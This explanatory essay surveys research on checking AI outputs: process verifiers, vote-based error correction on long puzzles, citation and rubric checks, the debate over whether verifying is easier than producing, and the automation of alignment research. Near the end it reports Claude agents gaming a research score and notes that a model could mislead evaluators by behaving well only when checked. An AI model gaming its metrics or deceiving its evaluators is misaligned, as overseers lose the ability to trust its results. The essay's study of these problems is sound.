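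When each step builds on the last, catching a mistake before the answer is complete helps. A *process verifier* judges unfinished answers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an ideal one, which accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it correct. In the paper's simplest example, a model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the only correct answer is a row of D zeros. On average, retrying the whole row takes D × 2^D calls to the model, while retrying each digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

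An ideal process verifier can be much harder to build than a check of the finished answer. Suppose we have weights of 4, 7, 9 and 14 kilograms and want to pick some that add up to 18. Anyone can check that 4 + 14 works. But to reject 7 as a first pick, we have to know that no combination of 4, 9 and 14 makes 11. For long lists of large numbers, nobody knows a fast way to check this. Developers therefore usually train a network to estimate whether a partial answer is promising, and the network makes mistakes.

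Retrying step by step also changes how often each correct answer appears, while restarting from the beginning keeps the original proportions. Suppose a model writes three random digits, each 0 or 1, and any answer with at least one 0 is correct. Whole retries return each of the seven correct answers equally often. With step-by-step retries, the verifier accepts everything until the model has written 11, and then accepts only a 0. The answer 110 therefore appears a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer.

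Small errors in a process verifier can have large effects in long answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and any answer without a c is correct. A fair sample of correct answers would contain a and b equally often. If the verifier's scores are 10% too high whenever a partial answer ends in a, each letter has a 52.4% chance of being an a. An answer of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. All the answers are still correct, but their distribution is almost nothing like that of a fair sample.

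In another of their examples, the scores are accurate but arrive one step late. They can't help the model choose its next step, so step-by-step guidance works no better than no guidance. They can still show that the previous step was a mistake, which is useful if the program can go back and change it.

Going back in this way is called *backtracking*. In Botta and colleagues' version, when the verifier rejects a partial answer, the program erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the model's most probable ones. They tested this on writing balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python functions, and found that it improved accuracy and reduced computation.

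Rohatgi and colleagues add a mathematical guarantee. Their method, VGB, moves at random through the tree of possible partial answers, either adding a step or erasing the last one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores. In the long run, how often it reaches a finished answer depends on that answer's score and not on the scores of the partial answers along the way, so errors in the intermediate scores don't accumulate. But VGB still needs a good score for the finished answer, and we don't have one for the bus report.

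### A million steps without an error

On some tasks, voting on each step can replace a verifier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

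Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each step, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The full solution contained no errors.

If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

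p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, we would expect about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces this to about one error and gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of three raises that chance to 99.9%. The lead we need grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

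The program also discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Roughly one in ten responses longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The model only had to follow a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues supplied. Each position has one correct next move under that strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for identical answers. The model's mistakes were rare and seldom repeated. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, although one step in the full solution took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to study long chains of steps.

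*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) shows how the method fails when a few steps are much harder than the rest. In its puzzle, Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes only 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side. Most steps were easy for the models tested, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time and kept making the same mistake. If a model is right 40% of the time on such a step, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces on each side, but never with 15.

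The remedy is to give the model slightly more context. If the votes on a step disagree, the model works out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 pieces on each side. But if all the votes agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

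The bus report has many more hard steps than either puzzle, and a program can't count votes on its paragraphs by looking for identical text. Meyerson and colleagues expect that an AI model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but its judgments would add errors.

### Citations and rubrics

Factual statements are among the easiest parts of a report to check if each one cites a source. The simplest check is whether the source exists. mochenyang (2026) points out in *LLM's Verification Problem* that anyone can click on a web address to see whether the model invented it. A program can do this for every citation and have the model replace the ones that fail.

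Checking whether the source supports the statement takes more work. The bus report might cite a real study for the claim that electric buses cost 40% less to run, when the study found this only on short city routes. An AI judge can compare the statement with the study, but AI judges often accept wrong answers. A statement can also match its source and still be wrong, because the study is wrong or out of date.

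Readers usually check only some of the citations. If 2 out of 40 are bad, someone who checks 10 at random will miss both 56% of the time. Checking 30 lowers this to 6%.

A *rubric* is a list of requirements that a judge marks one by one. For the bus report, it might require a comparison of costs over the life of a bus and an estimate of winter range. Splitting the judgment makes each decision simpler, but errors add up here too. Suppose there are ten requirements, and the judge ticks a fulfilled one 95% of the time and a missing one 10% of the time. If we demand all ten ticks, a complete report passes 60% of the time and a report that misses one requirement passes 6% of the time. If we accept nine or more, those rates rise to 91% and 66%.

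In the study of Olympiad proofs described earlier, AI judges agreed with experts less closely than two experts agreed with each other, even with a detailed marking scheme. Requirements such as "weighs the risks fairly" are more open to interpretation than a step in a proof, so agreement on reports and advice may well be lower.

### What a check of the parts misses

Every statement in the bus report could be true and the report could still mislead the council. It might fail to mention that the depot needs a new power connection, which would cost more than the buses save. An omission isn't one of the parts, so retrying the parts never reveals it. A rubric can catch it, but only if its author thought of the power connection. Checking each statement also misses misleading emphasis, such as three pages on quieter streets and one sentence on a large cost.

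The model may also have answered the wrong question. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example from systems in which one model splits a question into parts and another searches for the answers. The task was to find an earl's paternal grandmother. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, split the question and started with the earl's mother instead of his father. The search model made no mistakes, but it could not correct the plan. When a stronger model split the question, the same search model found the right person.

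Sometimes the user's request leaves out something important. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 400 bugs in programs by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the bugs were visible in a plain-English description of what the program did. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request was incomplete and the model filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, a program might remove records that the user wanted to keep.

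Their solution is to show users a description of the program that follows the code closely, highlight the lines most likely to differ from what the users wanted, and ask about those lines. This raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and benchmark. It works because users can often recognize a wrong guess even if they didn't think to rule it out beforehand.

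Parts can also be correct separately but not together. The bus report might give the price of a model with a small battery and the range of one with a large battery. Each figure is right, but no bus has both. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in an invented payment program. One component checks the digital signature on a list of fields, and another uses the account number, the recipient and the amount to make a transfer. The signature check works as documented, but if the account number isn't on the list, an attacker could change it without invalidating the signature.

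Mitchell and Wang propose adding separate claims about how the parts work together. If one of these claims is doubtful, the system rechecks the parts in light of that problem. They haven't yet built or tested the system. Checking every combination would also take a lot of work, since 20 parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Someone has to decide which combinations matter, and that decision is hard to check.

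### Is checking easier than producing?

Whether people can rely on AI models for open-ended work depends partly on how often checking an answer is easier than producing it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this is true of many tasks. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Some research questions require a search through a hundred websites, but the answer is easy to confirm once found. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

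For Wei, a task is easy to verify if it meets five conditions:

- There is an objectively right answer.
- Each check takes only seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result closely tracks the answer's real quality.
- The check can rank answers by quality instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument (quoted in Willison, 2025). He adds that it must be possible to start a new attempt, which a retry loop also requires.

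Wei acknowledges that some tasks don't fit this pattern. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. But he notes that preparation can make checking easier, because someone who has written an answer key or a set of tests can then check thousands of answers quickly.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that checking is easier than solving in general. He thinks the intuition comes from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than solving for many of these problems, but they are in the class because their solutions are easy to check, so we can't infer much from them about other problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no method can decide for every program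 whether it stops.

But we don't need to judge every possible program. If we can't tell whether a submitted program stops, we can reject it and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. This verifier rejects many correct answers, so we need more attempts, but the conversion theorem's guarantee still holds because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

Wentworth's side can answer that the reply works only if we can tell when we are unsure. A generator under pressure to pass may produce a program that seems certain to stop but doesn't. Defenders of checking respond that another person or AI model could point out the flaw, and that confirming a specific flaw is much easier than finding it. Debate is based on the same idea. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. We can fix every security hole a reviewer reports and still not know whether the program is secure.

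Wentworth also argues from everyday things in his house, such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched any of them closely, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so companies have little reason to fix them.

This is a good argument that buyers' checks are weak, but it doesn't show that producing is easier than checking. Most people who can't tell a good refrigerator from a mediocre one couldn't build either one. Checking can also be easier than producing without being good enough for retrying to work. Reviewing a bus report may take a tenth as long as writing one, but retrying won't make the report reliable if the reviewer keeps missing the same kind of mistake.

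Wei and Wentworth disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wei's law covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Wentworth objects that many important tasks aren't. They differ more on how far people can make the hard-to-verify tasks checkable. An answer key makes a competition problem checkable because someone already knows the answer, but nobody has a key for a decision whose outcome isn't known yet.

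### Checking alignment research

The dispute matters in practice for *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI companies have started to automate this research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of it are easier to check than others. What he calls "number go up" research aims to improve a clear numerical measure. "Normal science" tests ideas with experiments or mathematics. "Conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, can't be tested this way by the time we need to judge it, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing.

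Anthropic has automated research that aims to raise a measurable score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak AI model teaches a stronger one, and the score measures how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

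A program can calculate this score, so the agents could retry as often as their budget allowed. But the score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the real goal. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the agents also found ways to game it. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

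In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* covered more kinds of misbehavior, applying automated research to ten problems, including deception and flattery. The research closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On deception, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human researchers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many attempts can also inflate the score, so it's important to check the chosen method on held-out data.

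Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science, because researchers can repeat an experiment or test a new prediction. He worries most about conceptual research, which includes identifying new dangers and planning how to deal with them. Experts often disagree about which conceptual research is good, and splitting it into smaller questions may not help enough. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that a large team of people without training in physics could evaluate new work in string theory, even if each person judged only a small piece.

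Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They focus on the final step, when someone combines all the evidence to estimate whether a new AI system is safe. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start out even, and ten papers each double them. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence if it is, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 5%, even though no individual paper contains a mistake.

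They argue that AI-written research makes this problem worse. Copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and training on human approval favors the mistakes that reviewers miss. Methods such as debate don't yet offer a good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Other sciences often correct their errors through later experiments, but a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* similarly argues that work on making AI more capable ultimately faces objective tests such as revenue, and that researchers can usually recover from a failure and try again.

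The outputs of alignment research therefore differ greatly in how well we can check them:

| Output | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a theorem | A proof checker | Whether the theorem applies to real AI systems |
| An example of a model misbehaving | Running the example again | How often the model misbehaves elsewhere |
| Code for an experiment | Tests and review | Errors outside the tested cases |
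| A method that improves a score | A held-out test | Whether the score reflects the real goal |
| An experimental finding | Repeating it and testing new predictions | Whether it holds for more capable systems |
| A theory of a future danger | Expert argument | Errors and omissions that the experts share |
| An overall safety assessment | Expert judgment of all the evidence | Shared assumptions and missing evidence |

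Only the first two have checks that come close to soundness. An example of misbehavior works like a certificate, because anyone who can run it can see that the model is capable of misbehaving. But a safety assessment has to establish that the model never misbehaves, which no set of examples can prove.

Carlsmith proposes using the research we can check to improve how we judge the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also hide recent results in a specialized field from an AI model, then test whether people outside that field can use the model to reach the same results. Because the researchers know the right answers in these tests, they can measure how often a method of checking fails.

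He also suggests judging how a model works as well as what it produces. We trust a colleague's report partly because we believe they are trying to get it right, and evidence about a model's goals could give us a similar reason to trust its answers. If researchers can measure how its behavior changes as problems get harder, they may be able to predict how it will behave on problems they can't check. Those measurements would be much weaker evidence if the model were deliberately misleading them, because it could behave well whenever they could check its work.
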